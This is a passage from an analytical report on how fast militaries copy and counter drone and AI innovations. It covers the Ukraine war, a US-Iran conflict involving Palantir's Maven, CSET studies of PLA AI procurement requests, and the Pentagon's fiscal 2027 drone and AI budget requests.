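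It is unclear whether the cameras caused this. In a mid-January analysis republished by Kyiv Post, ISW attributed it to winter weather that had become less favourable to the attackers and to Russian commanders no longer pushing to meet year-end deadlines. Fog had helped the Russians, but deep cold hurt them because they relied on infantry who walked dozens of kilometres with few supplies. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, January 27, 2026* (2026) again attributes it "likely in part" to the weather.

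One piece of evidence fits the camera explanation better. Kyiv Post's *DeepState Data Shows Sharp Drop in Russian Territorial Gains in January* reports figures from the Ukrainian monitoring project DeepState showing that Russia took 245 square kilometres in January, about half as much as in November or December, although the number of attacks fell by only 4 percent. Each attack gained less ground on average, which could be because defenders saw better or because snow slowed the attackers. Comparing foggy days before and after a unit received thermal cameras would help to separate the two causes, but Axe has only totals for the whole front, which vary widely from week to week. In the weekly counts from Russia Matters, Russian gains went from 55 square miles to 9 and back to 51 between 2 and 22 December.

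With the refit, Ukraine seems to have closed a gap in its defences within weeks, which is good evidence for a short cycle. The collapse in Russian gains adds little to that evidence.

### Fibre-optic drones and the advantage of scale

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin cable as it flies, and the cable carries commands to the drone and video back to the operator. The drone gives off no radio signal, so an enemy cannot jam it or detect it by listening for transmissions. It can fly along a trench or into a building without losing contact. But the reel makes it heavier, slower and harder to steer, and the cable catches on trees and pylons.

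Fibre-optic drones are the Ukraine war's best test of whether scale matters more than invention. According to Kostiuk and colleagues, Ukraine began experimenting with them in 2022 but struggled to produce them in quantity, while Russia saw the technology and expanded production from November 2024. The Kyiv Independent, however, describes Russian forces as the first to introduce the drones, and the Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov conceded in RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's fiber-optic FPV drones on rise* that Russia had both developed a solution first and scaled it better. The accounts differ on who invented what, but in all of them Russia was the first to supply the drones to many units.

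Russia benefited considerably from fibre-optic drones. Its forces began using them by mid-2024, according to Euromaidan Press' *China's fiber optics just made Ukraine's drone advantage disappear* (2025). In early 2025 they used large numbers to cut Ukrainian supply lines in Russia's Kursk region, then expelled the Ukrainian army from the region. The Washington Post, quoted in an Atlantic Council analysis, called this the first time since 2022 that Russia had overtaken Ukraine in front-line drone technology. ISW puts the range of the Russian drones at about 7 kilometres in early spring 2025, 20 by summer and 50 to 60 by the end of the year. By September the head of a Russian drone producer was putting national output at more than 50,000 a month, in RBC-Ukraine's *Russia doubles fiber optic drone production*. He had an interest in giving a high figure, but Ukrainian observers also thought Russia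 was well ahead in volume.

Ukraine copied the fibre-optic drone. Its drone forces presented a locally designed reel, the Silkworm, in February 2025, and domestic production was surging by the middle of the year, according to another Atlantic Council analysis. The adaptation cycle therefore took roughly a year from the first Russian use, four times the upper end of Bendett's range. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that fibre-optic models made up 70 percent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard by September 2026, up from about a fifth.

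Countermeasures have been less successful than copying. Ukrainian units have set up rotating barriers of barbed wire to cut the drones' cables, and Ukrainian firms have built detectors that combine microphones with infrared lamps and cameras. Soldiers also shoot at the drones, whose large cable canisters make them easy to see. Yet use of the drones was still growing more than two years after Russia first deployed them. Russia lost its lead because Ukraine copied the drone, and both armies now face it.

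Russia may have scaled up first partly because of how its industry is structured. According to Just Security, Russia's state-owned giants work on long guaranteed contracts and are good at mass-producing a proven design, while the more than 500 Ukrainian firms that make drones can change them within weeks. Ukraine's Arms Monitor points out in *Drone warfare in Ukraine key trends* that Russia also has its own fibre factory in Saransk.

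Both armies depend on China for the rest. China has more than 60 percent of the world's capacity to make optical fibre, according to *俄烏戰爭光纖無人機發展受矚 俄中合作增威脅【獨家】* (2026), a report by Taiwan's Central News Agency. *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (Safronov, 2026) reports that one Chinese company was selling 100-kilometre reels on the Russian market by November 2026. Demand has pushed up the price. *Стало известно, что осложнит выпуск дронов на Украине* (Nikolaev, 2026), published on Russian state television's website, relays Financial Times figures in which a kilometre of drone fibre rose from about $4 in spring 2026 to $30 in November. At those prices, the cable for a 20-kilometre flight would have gone from about $80 to $600, more than the $300 to $400 that an ordinary FPV drone costs. Ukraine suffers more from this because hundreds of separate companies and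 middlemen buy its fibre. This variety of firms helps Ukraine to invent but makes it a weak buyer when a component runs short.

### The shift back to Ukraine in 2026

Russia's advantage did not last either. ISW's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (May 2026) concludes that Ukraine had regained an overall lead in drones. Russian forces gained 2.9 square kilometres a day in the first four months of 2026, compared with 9.76 in the same months of 2025. In April 2026 they lost 116 square kilometres more than they took. These figures exclude areas that small Russian groups had infiltrated but did not control. Even with those areas included, the advance slowed by more than half.

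Horowitz and colleagues attribute much of the change to the number and range of Ukraine's drones. Ukraine made an estimated four million drones and other robotic systems in 2025 and was on course to make five to six million in 2026. More of its drones could now hit roads, radars and jammers 30 to 100 kilometres behind the front. The American-supplied Hornet, which costs under $10,000 and flies 150 kilometres, attacked trucks on the highways that supply occupied Crimea. Horowitz and colleagues say Ukraine was fielding such weapons "faster than Russia can develop effective countermeasures", which gave it a temporary advantage.

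ISW lists several other causes and declines to name a main one. SpaceX cut off Russian users of its Starlink satellite internet. Ukraine had introduced army corps, which improved its planning, and had spent months destroying Russian air defences. It had also been hunting the pilots of Rubikon, Russia's elite drone unit, since at least August 2025. Russia tried to expand Rubikon at the same time, and the quality of the unit's recruits and training probably fell.

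Rubikon's decline illustrates the limits of adoption capacity. Russia still had plenty of drones, but it was running short of people who could use them as well as the first few hundred had. A lead that depends on a small group of experts can end when those experts die or their unit grows too quickly, even if the other side invents nothing new.

Both analyses predicted that Ukraine's advantage would be temporary, and ISW expected it to last until Russian innovation caught up. By October there were signs that Russia was catching up, at least in long-range attack. Moroziuk (2026), in *'Very difficult to defeat'*, describes Russian drones over Kyiv that carry cameras and form mesh networks, in which each aircraft can relay signals for the others. Pilots could use them for precise strikes deep inside Ukraine.

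### One design in three armies

The aircraft over Kyiv are based on the Shahed-136, an Iranian design that three armies have used. It is a slow one-way attack drone made largely from commercial parts. Russia began firing it at Ukrainian cities in late 2022 under the name Geran-2. Each drone cost an estimated $20,000 to $50,000 to make, while the missiles Ukraine fired at them cost over $1 million. An interceptor for the Soviet-era S-300 system cost $1.3 million, 26 times the highest estimate for a drone.

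In 2023 Russia started building the drones itself, under a franchise agreement with Iran worth $1.75 billion. It planned to make 6,000 at a factory in Tatarstan by 2025. Output went far beyond that, and ISW counted more than 54,000 long-range drones launched at Ukraine in 2025. In 2024 Russia added radar-absorbing material, modems for mobile-phone networks and antennas that filter out jamming. It also introduced a foam decoy that cost about $10,000. A jet-powered version of the drone followed in 2025.

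Ukraine needed about three years to find an affordable defense against Shahed drones. In 2023 it put thousands of microphones on masts and poles to track the drones by their engine noise, and sent machine-gun teams to shoot them down. By 2025 it had fast interceptor drones that ram the Shaheds. Kostiuk and colleagues put the price of an interceptor near $1,000, while Just Security gives $2,500 for the best-known model, the Sting. Ukrainian firms were making up to 1,000 interceptors a day by early 2026, and in February interceptors accounted for 70 percent of the Shaheds shot down in the Kyiv region.

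The United States also copied the Shahed. American engineers used examples recovered in Ukraine to build their own version, LUCAS, "within months", according to Just Security. US Central Command announced its first squadron of the drones, which cost about $35,000 each, in December 2025, some three years after Russia first used the Shahed in Ukraine. The engineering was quick, but the Pentagon took a long time to decide that it wanted such a weapon. Estimates that measure imitation from when engineers begin work will therefore make rivals look faster than they are.

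Countermeasures also crossed borders slowly. In March 2026, after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iran launched hundreds of Shaheds at Gulf states. The American air defences there worked as designed, but stocks of interceptors ran down fast. A Patriot missile costs over $3 million, and Lockheed Martin had made only about 600 of the most advanced type in the previous year. The Shahed was by then a familiar weapon with a known, cheap countermeasure, but it was effective again because the Gulf states had not adopted what Ukraine had learned. Several of them have since agreed to buy Ukrainian air defences.

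What China learns from these wars may depend on its partners. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that smaller wars serve as testing grounds for military AI and that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange knowledge about it. They think such wars probably speed up the competition between great powers, but they don't claim to know by how much. The Ifri team worries more specifically that Chinese and Russian AI models are being trained on battlefield data. This could give the PLA some of the combat experience that its own forces lack.

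### Command software and Maven in the Iran war

Most of these inventions are hardware, and the AI among them is modest. Kostiuk and colleagues found that AI in Ukraine mainly speeds up the work of human operators, who keep control of lethal decisions. It sorts drone video, corrects routes and guides the last moments of an attack. Software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer, trained on data from more than 82,000 combat missions, lets several drones coordinate their routes and timing. Units typically use it to fly three to eight drones at once, far fewer than the hundreds that military theorists have imagined. Soldiers at the front remain wary, because communications fail and the extra equipment makes each drone more expensive.

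Command software has developed more slowly than drones. Ukraine's Delta system, which combines drone video, satellite images and reports on one map, began as a volunteers' project in 2017. The defence ministry authorised it in 2023 and extended it to all forces only in August 2025. Kostiuk and colleagues trace Ukraine's strength in such software to a decade of learning that began with the fighting of 2014. They describe no Russian copy that wiped out the benefit. An advantage in command software may therefore take longer to build and last longer than one in drones, although one country's experience is weak evidence for a general rule.

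The United States used command software on a much larger scale against Iran. Palantir's Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Iran had no comparable system and no evident way to interfere with Maven. Its drone attacks on the Gulf states put pressure on another part of the American position but did not disrupt the targeting software.

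One of the American strikes hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir maintains there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven was reportedly running Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

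Until the findings are public, nobody outside the investigation can say whether the software, the data or the people who approved the target failed. The three are hard to separate anyway. If a database still lists a building's former use, faster software will pass on the error sooner and leave people less time to notice it.

The campaign offers little evidence of how long such an advantage would last against China. Iran was too weak to copy Maven and had little time to try during the war. China could observe the pace of the American strikes but not the software behind them.

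### From the Ukrainian front to the Pacific

The fast cycle in Ukraine depends on conditions that the United States and China do not share, most importantly daily combat. Ukrainian engineers work beside the units that use their drones and return modified versions within weeks, and some brigades rework up to half of the drones they receive before flying them. They learn about the enemy's latest jammer from every failed attack. The United States and China are at peace and can learn only from exercises, espionage and other countries' wars. Axe puts the American development cycle at three or four years and notes that the US Army is only now buying its first heavy bomber drones, a type that Ukraine improvised in spring 2022.

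If the two countries did fight, both would reveal many untested systems in the first days, and the cycle would speed up. How much that mattered would depend on the length of the war. A conflict of a few weeks could end before either side had finished its first major adaptation, so the weapons already in stock would matter more than the ability to improve them. The ability to improve weapons could become more important than the initial stock in a war of several years, as in Ukraine.

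The pace of copying and countering also depends on price. An army can throw away a $400 drone when it stops working and order a different one, but it cannot do that with a destroyer or a stealth aircraft. A war in the western Pacific would involve many of both.

Distance is a further problem. In Ukraine, drones threaten anything that moves within 15 to 25 kilometres of the front line. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, which is too far for most FPV drones and even for the 100-kilometre fibre-optic reels on sale in Russia. Long-range drones like the Shahed could cross it, but Ukraine took years to adapt to those.

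Ukraine's campaign in the Black Sea is a closer parallel, and the cycle there was also slow. Ukraine sent explosive drone boats against single ships in 2022 and 2023, then in groups, and by 2025 in several groups of tens of boats with different tasks. Drone boats, missiles and aerial drones together disabled or destroyed about a third of Russia's pre-war Black Sea Fleet and pushed most of the rest from Crimea to the port of Novorossiysk. Russia tried booms, nets, gunfire and patrol craft, which struggled against combined attacks for much of that time, and it made Novorossiysk a difficult target only gradually. A navy cannot rebuild its ships in a workshop behind the front, and Ukraine kept its advantage at sea for about three years, longer than either side kept one on land.

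## What Chinese military procurement documents show

The PLA's procurement requests are one source of peacetime evidence on how China responds to American military AI. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. It sets out much of the evidence behind the *Foreign Affairs* essay, which the same three CSET researchers wrote.

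### How CSET found and read the requests

The documents invite Chinese companies to bid for work. They include open tenders, requests for price quotations and early notices that a unit intends to buy something. The researchers used a list of keywords and GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI language model, to pick out the documents related to AI. Their broad definition covered software that learns or makes decisions, hardware that might run such software, and the collection or labelling of data. The model also translated the documents and extracted the main details. The researchers then read a large subset themselves and consulted the original Chinese.

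The February study focuses on command, communications, cyber-operations, surveillance and targeting, and leaves most requests for robots, autonomous vehicles, chips and satellites to later reports. It therefore covers few of the drones that have been adapted fastest in Ukraine. In April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* still described the reports on language models and chips as forthcoming.

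The study's main finding is that most of the requests have small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. Probasco and colleagues give no average budget and do not count requests by technology or military task, because many were vague or combined several purposes. When they report "many" requests for something, they are describing an impression from careful reading rather than a count. Other researchers would find that impression hard to check, because the documents are no longer online and the study does not identify individual requests due to their sensitivity, though the researchers invite questions about their sources.

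### Requests that resemble American programmes

The comparisons with Replicator and with the Pentagon's joint command-and-control programme come from the Foreign Affairs essay, not the longer study. But the study describes requests that fit the second comparison. One called for a "collaborative tactical cloud" to coordinate fire and reconnaissance across land, sea and air, and another for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles.

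Dates would help to distinguish copying from coincidence, but neither the study nor the essay gives them for the matching requests. The Pentagon announced Replicator in August 2023, so a Chinese request for cheap drones from spring 2023 could not have been copied from it, while one from 2024 might have been. Probasco and colleagues also point out that many militaries want software of this kind, and mention Israeli and Ukrainian systems alongside the American Maven. China might have taken the idea from any of them.

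Some less striking requests are better evidence of deliberate learning from abroad. The PLA wanted software to gather and summarise foreign laboratory research, technology trends and think-tank reports. It also wanted rapid translation of Ukrainian texts, documents and images. The purpose of the translation is unknown, but a military trying to learn from the war in Ukraine would need it.

### Requests aimed at American strengths

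The evidence that China is looking for countermeasures is firmer, because the requests correspond to specific American advantages. American submarines are harder to detect than China's, and the PLA asked for AI that could recognise submarines from sonar recordings, help torpedoes home in on their targets and build three-dimensional images of small underwater objects. Other projects would combine data from several kinds of sensor to track surface ships. Success against submarines would matter for nuclear deterrence as well as for a war over Taiwan.

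For space operations, the PLA sought algorithms to calculate a satellite's orbit and orientation, along with tools to detect and interfere with satellite communications. According to the Foreign Affairs essay, China is also pursuing small robots that could latch onto an adversary's satellite and disable it.

Some of these projects may not be weapons, or even AI. The Chinese word for "target" can also mean any object that a sensor detects, and some of the space "algorithms" may be ordinary orbital mechanics. Data on the seabed and ocean currents is also useful to fishing fleets and climate scientists. Probasco and colleagues assume a military or security purpose because the PLA is the buyer, which is reasonable but may be wrong for individual projects.

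The maritime requests also suggest that this part of the competition is slow. The PLA was still commissioning basic work on underwater noise, salinity and temperature, which it needs before software can pick out an unusual sound. The requests show that China wanted to overcome an American advantage that had already lasted for decades, but they don't show that it could do so within months.

### Propaganda tools and help for weak officers

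Other requests are not obviously modelled on any of the best-known American programmes. One described an "intelligent deepfake system" that would collect video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages. Operators could then replace people's faces in videos or generate whole scenes with sound. Another asked for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet. The PLA also wanted a platform to simulate how information spreads through online social networks, and tools to predict unrest from news, social media and business data.

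Distrust of their own officers' judgement gives Chinese leaders a particular reason to want decision-support systems. The PLA calls this problem the "five incapables". *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, lists the five tasks that officers often struggle with: judging a situation independently, understanding what their superiors intend, making their own operational decisions, deploying forces and handling surprises. Software that assesses a situation and proposes a response could help with most of these. The American military also buys such software, but its policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" from trained personnel. Bresnick and colleagues fear that the PLA will let AI replace that judgement.

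The contrast may be less sharp than it looks, because Bresnick and colleagues compare thousands of Chinese documents with a few prominent American programmes rather than with a similar collection of Pentagon requests. They could have missed American projects that resemble the Chinese ones. But if the two militaries do want different things from AI, it makes little sense to describe one as six months ahead of the other.

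### Short deadlines and small contracts

The deadline of three to six months covers only the time a contractor has to finish a project after signing, so it can't be compared directly with a full adaptation cycle in the war in Ukraine. After the contractor delivers a prototype, the PLA still has to test it, pay for a larger order, connect it to existing equipment and train people to use it. Probasco and colleagues think many of the requests are trial purchases and that the PLA may have low expectations of each one. They also expect quick trials to help the PLA learn sooner which ideas fail.

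An earlier CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), covers 2,857 notices in which the PLA announced the winner of an AI-related contract in 2023 or 2024. The 2,090 contracts with a listed price total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000, which would buy seven American LUCAS drones. If China spends $300 billion a year on its armed forces, the total is less than 0.1% of two years' spending.

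Small contracts are weak evidence that drones are being fielded at scale, but they are harder to interpret for software. Copying a finished program costs almost nothing, so the PLA could in principle use a $256,000 planning tool across the whole force. But it would have to adapt the tool to different sensors and networks, and the original contract price may not cover that work.

The sums may also be small because the PLA makes only some of its purchases in public. It publishes requests partly to reach companies that have never worked for the military, and it has less reason to advertise a large programme that a state arms manufacturer is already building. The CSET collection contains no classified documents, and the researchers found no requests for major weapons in it. The small sums are therefore good evidence that the PLA runs many cheap experiments with AI, but weak evidence that most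 of its AI spending goes to them.

Large follow-on orders would be a better sign that the experiments were turning into fielded systems. The number of award notices rose 20 percent, from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, although McFaul and colleagues give the increase as 16 percent. The total value rose by only 12.5 percent, so the average value per notice fell slightly. The comparison is rough because some notices gave no price, but the pattern looks more like continued experimentation than a shift to mass production.

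Some requests never lead to a delivery. WireScreen's *Red line*, an analysis of the PLA's attempts to obtain American chips, describes failed tenders and shortages of suppliers. The two CSET collections contain fewer than a third as many awards as requests, but this ratio is not a success rate because a project can produce more than one request, the PLA may not announce every winner, and a set of award notices from early 2023 is missing.

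### State firms and new suppliers

China's leaders have tried for years to bring civilian technology into the armed forces, a policy known as military-civil fusion. The award notices offer a partial test of that policy. McFaul and colleagues examined the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts. Of the 15 that won the most, 11 were state-owned companies or research institutes with links to the defence sector. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state manufacturer of radars and other military electronics, won 90 contracts, the most of any state company.

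| Type of supplier | Organisations | Value of contracts with a known price | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |
| Companies that report no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |

State-owned companies received 63 percent of the money in the table. Companies that report no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but most were small. They won 61 percent of the contracts they are known to have bid for, and state-owned companies won 63 percent of theirs. These similar rates suggest real competition, although the notices list only the three strongest bidders for each contract and so leave out many of the losers.

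A company that reports no state ownership may still have ties to the state. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded the drone manufacturer Sichuan Tengden in 2016, and two regional governments invested heavily in it. It is still one of the first known companies outside the state sector to sell the PLA a complete weapon system. The PLA's missile force has flown Tengden's TB-001 drone on surveillance missions around Japan and Taiwan. According to the US Army's Transformation and Training Command (T2COM, 2025), drones of this kind can search for American and Taiwanese ships and missile batteries.

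Many of the requests that Probasco and colleagues read required bidders to have been in business for at least three years. This requirement excludes younger companies, even from projects that may last only three months, and works against the PLA's apparent wish to find new suppliers.

China has both small companies, like those that make Ukraine quick to adapt, and large state manufacturers, like those that let Russia produce in volume. It could in theory let small companies experiment, then pass the best designs to state factories, which would suit a competition that rewards scale. Neither CSET study follows a design through that process, so it is unclear how often this happens or how long it takes.

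### What has reached the troops

Wang and colleagues at RAND looked more directly at how the PLA uses AI. They reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 academic journals and Chinese military news, dated January 2024 to July 2025. Most of the research was about what the PLA calls "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to hitting it, but army, navy and air force units reported using AI to manage warehouses, and many accounts described its use in education and simulated training. They found only conceptual discussion of faster combat decisions and of groups of machines that coordinate with each other, with no concrete applications or published results.

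The pattern could reflect secrecy as much as slow progress. Chinese media cover military logistics in a depth they rarely give weapons, so an AI warehouse is more likely to appear in a newspaper than an AI targeting system. Wang and colleagues also had to rely on abstracts or summaries for some of the journal articles, and they warn that academic work may not represent what units do.

Public demonstrations have been more impressive. In January 2026, Chinese state television reported that a single operator at the National University of Defense Technology could control more than 200 drones, which flew in formation and divided tasks among themselves. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) describes a similar claim by CETC engineers that one person could control 96 drones and that the swarm could finish its mission with no signal.

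Ukrainian units fly far smaller groups of drones, but they do it while an enemy is jamming and shooting at them. A demonstration without an enemy does not show whether 200 drones could still tell targets from decoys under fire. State television reported a claim by the manufacturer, CETC, that its drones can work without a signal. If that is true, they would be immune to the jamming that shaped the first years of the war in Ukraine.

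Command software seems further from use. The National Bureau of Asian Research chapter *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* reports that Chinese military researchers see AI-enabled battlefield command as the next development, but a distant one. It concludes that nobody can accurately measure from open sources how far AI has spread through the PLA's current forces. McFaul and Bresnick are also cautious about adoption, even though the newer documents they reviewed include a request for a system that would use a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to command groups of uncrewed vehicles.

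### Scarce data and inexperienced officers

The PLA can afford many experiments, so its adoption capacity probably depends more on organisation than on money. The articles that the RAND team reviewed describe obstacles including a lack of suitable data and a lack of officers who understand AI.

Underwater sensors have limited range and quality, and few datasets describe underwater environments. There is also little real data on complex air combat. Chinese researchers propose collecting more data during exercises, standardising measurements so that different systems can share them, and designing algorithms that learn from small samples. They also suggest generating artificial data in simulations. That would help with situations the PLA already understands, but a simulated American radar can only behave as its Chinese programmers expect, so an AI trained against it will learn any mistakes they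 make about the real one.

AI is supposed to help officers who struggle to judge a situation, but those officers may also struggle to notice when the software has misjudged it. Liu Kui, of the PLA's Nanjing Army Command College, argues that a model cannot take responsibility for what it recommends, so its users must ask suitable questions and understand its limits. Chinese military writers also warn of "information cocoons", in which commanders stop looking for explanations or options that the system has not offered them. Even good advice is less useful if a junior commander has to wait for permission to act on it, and CEPA's *China Bets Big on Military AI* says the PLA's centralised decision-making may prevent it from making full use of decision-support systems.

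Chinese researchers have suggested standard courses in AI and a library of worked examples. One group proposes sending officers to work on large national construction projects, where they could practise with AI before returning to their units. Wang and colleagues suggest that foreign analysts watch for such transfers as a sign of progress. Retraining an officer corps is likely to take years, but a contractor can deliver a prototype in three to six months. The PLA could therefore have decision-support software in service well before it has many officers who know when to overrule it.

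## What American budgets and programmes show

The Pentagon publishes much more about its spending than the PLA does, so American budgets are a better test of whether military AI has set off an arms race in the strict sense. They also show how the United States intends to field drones in large numbers and what obstacles it faces.

### The spending test

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre argued against the term "arms race" partly because military spending on AI was small. He cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI-related research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 percent of a budget of over $700 billion. Private companies invested far more in AI, but most of that money did not go into weapons.

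This test is weak because Wallace defined an arms race by how fast military spending grows, and one year's share of the budget cannot show growth. Spending on any new technology also starts small. Still, AI's 0.7 percent share in 2020 was too small to push up the budget as a whole, which is what Wallace measured.

James Lewis, who writes on technology policy for CEPA, rejects the phrase "arms race" for AI. In earlier arms races anyone could count the battleships or missiles, but there is little agreement on what to count in AI. Dozens of private companies do most of the work for profit, and better AI doesn't automatically make a country more powerful. Lewis adds that politicians usually declare an arms race when they want more spending, and that nobody talked about an "internet arms race" 25 years ago.

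Scharre's objection applies better to language models than to drones. Attack drones are weapons, and the Pentagon now plans to buy hundreds of thousands of them. Scharre also allows for a looser meaning of "arms race", borrowed from biology, where predators and prey keep adapting to each other. That meaning has no spending threshold, and the drone war between Russia and Ukraine clearly fits it.

### The fiscal 2027 request

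In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2027. The request included $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), an office created in 2025 to test autonomous systems and make them work together. DAWG had received $225.9 million the year before. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes this as apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office.

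The new figure is 242 times the old one, but the comparison is misleading because $225.9 million was the budget of a single office. Across all its offices, the Pentagon had sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for defences against drones in fiscal 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*. The 2027 request for drones, counter-drone weapons and related systems was about $75 billion, roughly four and a half times the combined 2026 figure. This comparison is also rough, because the 2027 total includes some munitions and logistics that the 2026 figures may leave out. Part of DAWG's increase may be money that other offices would once have held, since DAWG absorbed the Replicator Initiative and will pay for many programmes run by the army, navy and air force.

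Most of the drone money is not for AI. All but $1 billion of DAWG's request belongs to a $53.6 billion plan called Drone Dominance. Breaking Defense's *Here's what's at risk if the Pentagon's $350B reconciliation gambit fails* (2026) lists $16.9 billion to buy uncrewed systems, $14.4 billion for counter-drone systems and $13.5 billion for logistics. Another $4.5 billion would go to "collaborative autonomy", the item closest to AI. Outside the drone plan, the Pentagon asked for $46 billion to build its own AI infrastructure and $2.4 billion for AI capabilities whose details are classified.

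The result of Scharre's test now depends on which of these items count as military AI. Each row below adds to the one above it.

| What counts as military AI | Running total | Share of the $1.5 trillion request |
|---|---|---|
| Classified AI capabilities | $2.4 billion | 0.2% |
| Plus collaborative autonomy | $6.9 billion | 0.5% |
| Plus AI infrastructure | $52.9 billion | 3.5% |
| Plus the rest of the drone plan | $102 billion | 6.8% |

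The narrowest count is below Scharre's 0.7 percent and the broadest is almost ten times as high. The third row is perhaps the fairest comparison, though Scharre's figure covered only research and development, while much of the $46 billion would presumably be spent on buildings and computers. Military AI has become a large item, but even the broadest count is less than a quarter of the increase the Pentagon wants in its total budget.

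### What Congress has done

Nearly all of the $102 billion depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget measures by a simple majority, so Republicans could approve the money without Democratic votes. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, says reconciliation gives the Pentagon more freedom over when to commit the funds, which suits a one-time increase and technology that changes quickly. A short adaptation cycle strengthens his argument, because drones specified in an annual budget may be outdated by the time the military buys them.

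By December 2026, Congress had not approved the defence money sought through reconciliation. In the spring, it set up a reconciliation bill with about $72 billion, mainly for immigration enforcement, and left defence for later. The House adopted a separate $95 billion plan in July by 216 votes to 214, according to PBS's *House Republicans adopt $95 billion package for the Iran war*, but the plan faced scepticism in the Senate. In late November, Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons* that Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, thought Congress had run out of time for reconciliation.

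The ordinary spending bills would give DAWG far less. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Defense Subcommittee Bill Summary* lists $1 billion in the House version. Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027* reports that the Senate committee's version adds $3 billion to fund more of the drone effort through the regular budget. If that comes on top of the $1 billion in the Pentagon's regular request, DAWG would get about $4 billion, 18 times its 2026 budget but 7 percent of what the Pentagon wanted.

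Neither version was law by mid-November, when the Pentagon was operating under a continuing resolution, which keeps funding at roughly the previous year's level and normally prevents new programmes from starting. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the annual defence policy bill. It authorises $1.141 trillion, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026), but an authorisation only sets policy and spending limits. The appropriations bills have to provide the money.

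The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that one-time money is a poor way to build up production, because companies invest in research and factories when they can count on steady orders. The committee also found that almost a year after the 2025 reconciliation law passed, the Pentagon had committed only half of the law's money, a slower rate than for ordinary funds.

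One-time money is useful when the regular budget is late. The deputy director of Golden Dome, a planned missile shield, argued in November that reconciliation funds from 2026 had kept the continuing resolution from slowing the project, as DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports. Such funds can keep a project going for some months, but a drone manufacturer deciding whether to build a factory needs to know about orders several years ahead.

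Without the extra money it has requested through budget reconciliation, the Pentagon would have to choose between expensive weapons and cheap drones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon's $350 Billion Reconciliation Request*. Officials can support both while they expect that money, so their choice without it would be better evidence of how much they value scale.

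### China's budget and Wallace's definition

China announced a defence budget of about 1.91 trillion yuan (roughly $275 billion) for 2026, 7 percent more than in 2025. It announced growth of 7.2 percent in each of the three previous years. Prices in China have barely risen in this period, so growth after inflation is probably close to these figures. That is above Wallace's historical norm of 4 to 5 percent, but below the 10 percent that would suggest an arms race.

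Most outside analysts think China spends more on its military than it announces. The Pentagon's 2024 report on the Chinese military put the real total at 40 to 90 percent above the official budget, or $330 billion to $450 billion. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated $314 billion for the same year. An American Enterprise Institute study put the figure at $711 billion for 2022, partly by adjusting for lower Chinese wages and prices.

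These estimates matter a great deal for comparing the two militaries, but less for Wallace's test. If hidden spending stays at a fixed proportion of the official budget, both grow at the same rate. Suppose China announces 100 units and hides another 60. For the total to grow by 10 percent while the official budget grows by 7, hidden spending would have to grow by 15 percent. It could be growing that fast, but a high estimate of total spending does not show how fast the hidden part is growing.

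The measured growth in American budgets depends heavily on how one counts money from reconciliation laws. The 2026 total already includes one-time money from the previous year's law, so a fair comparison has to count such money in both years.

| Measure of the American budget | Fiscal 2026 | Proposed for fiscal 2027 | Growth before inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole defence budget, with reconciliation | About $1,056 billion | $1,500 billion | 42% |
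| Whole defence budget, if no new reconciliation bill passes | About $1,056 billion | $1,150 billion | 9% |
| Defence appropriations bill only | $839 billion | $1,072 billion | 28% |

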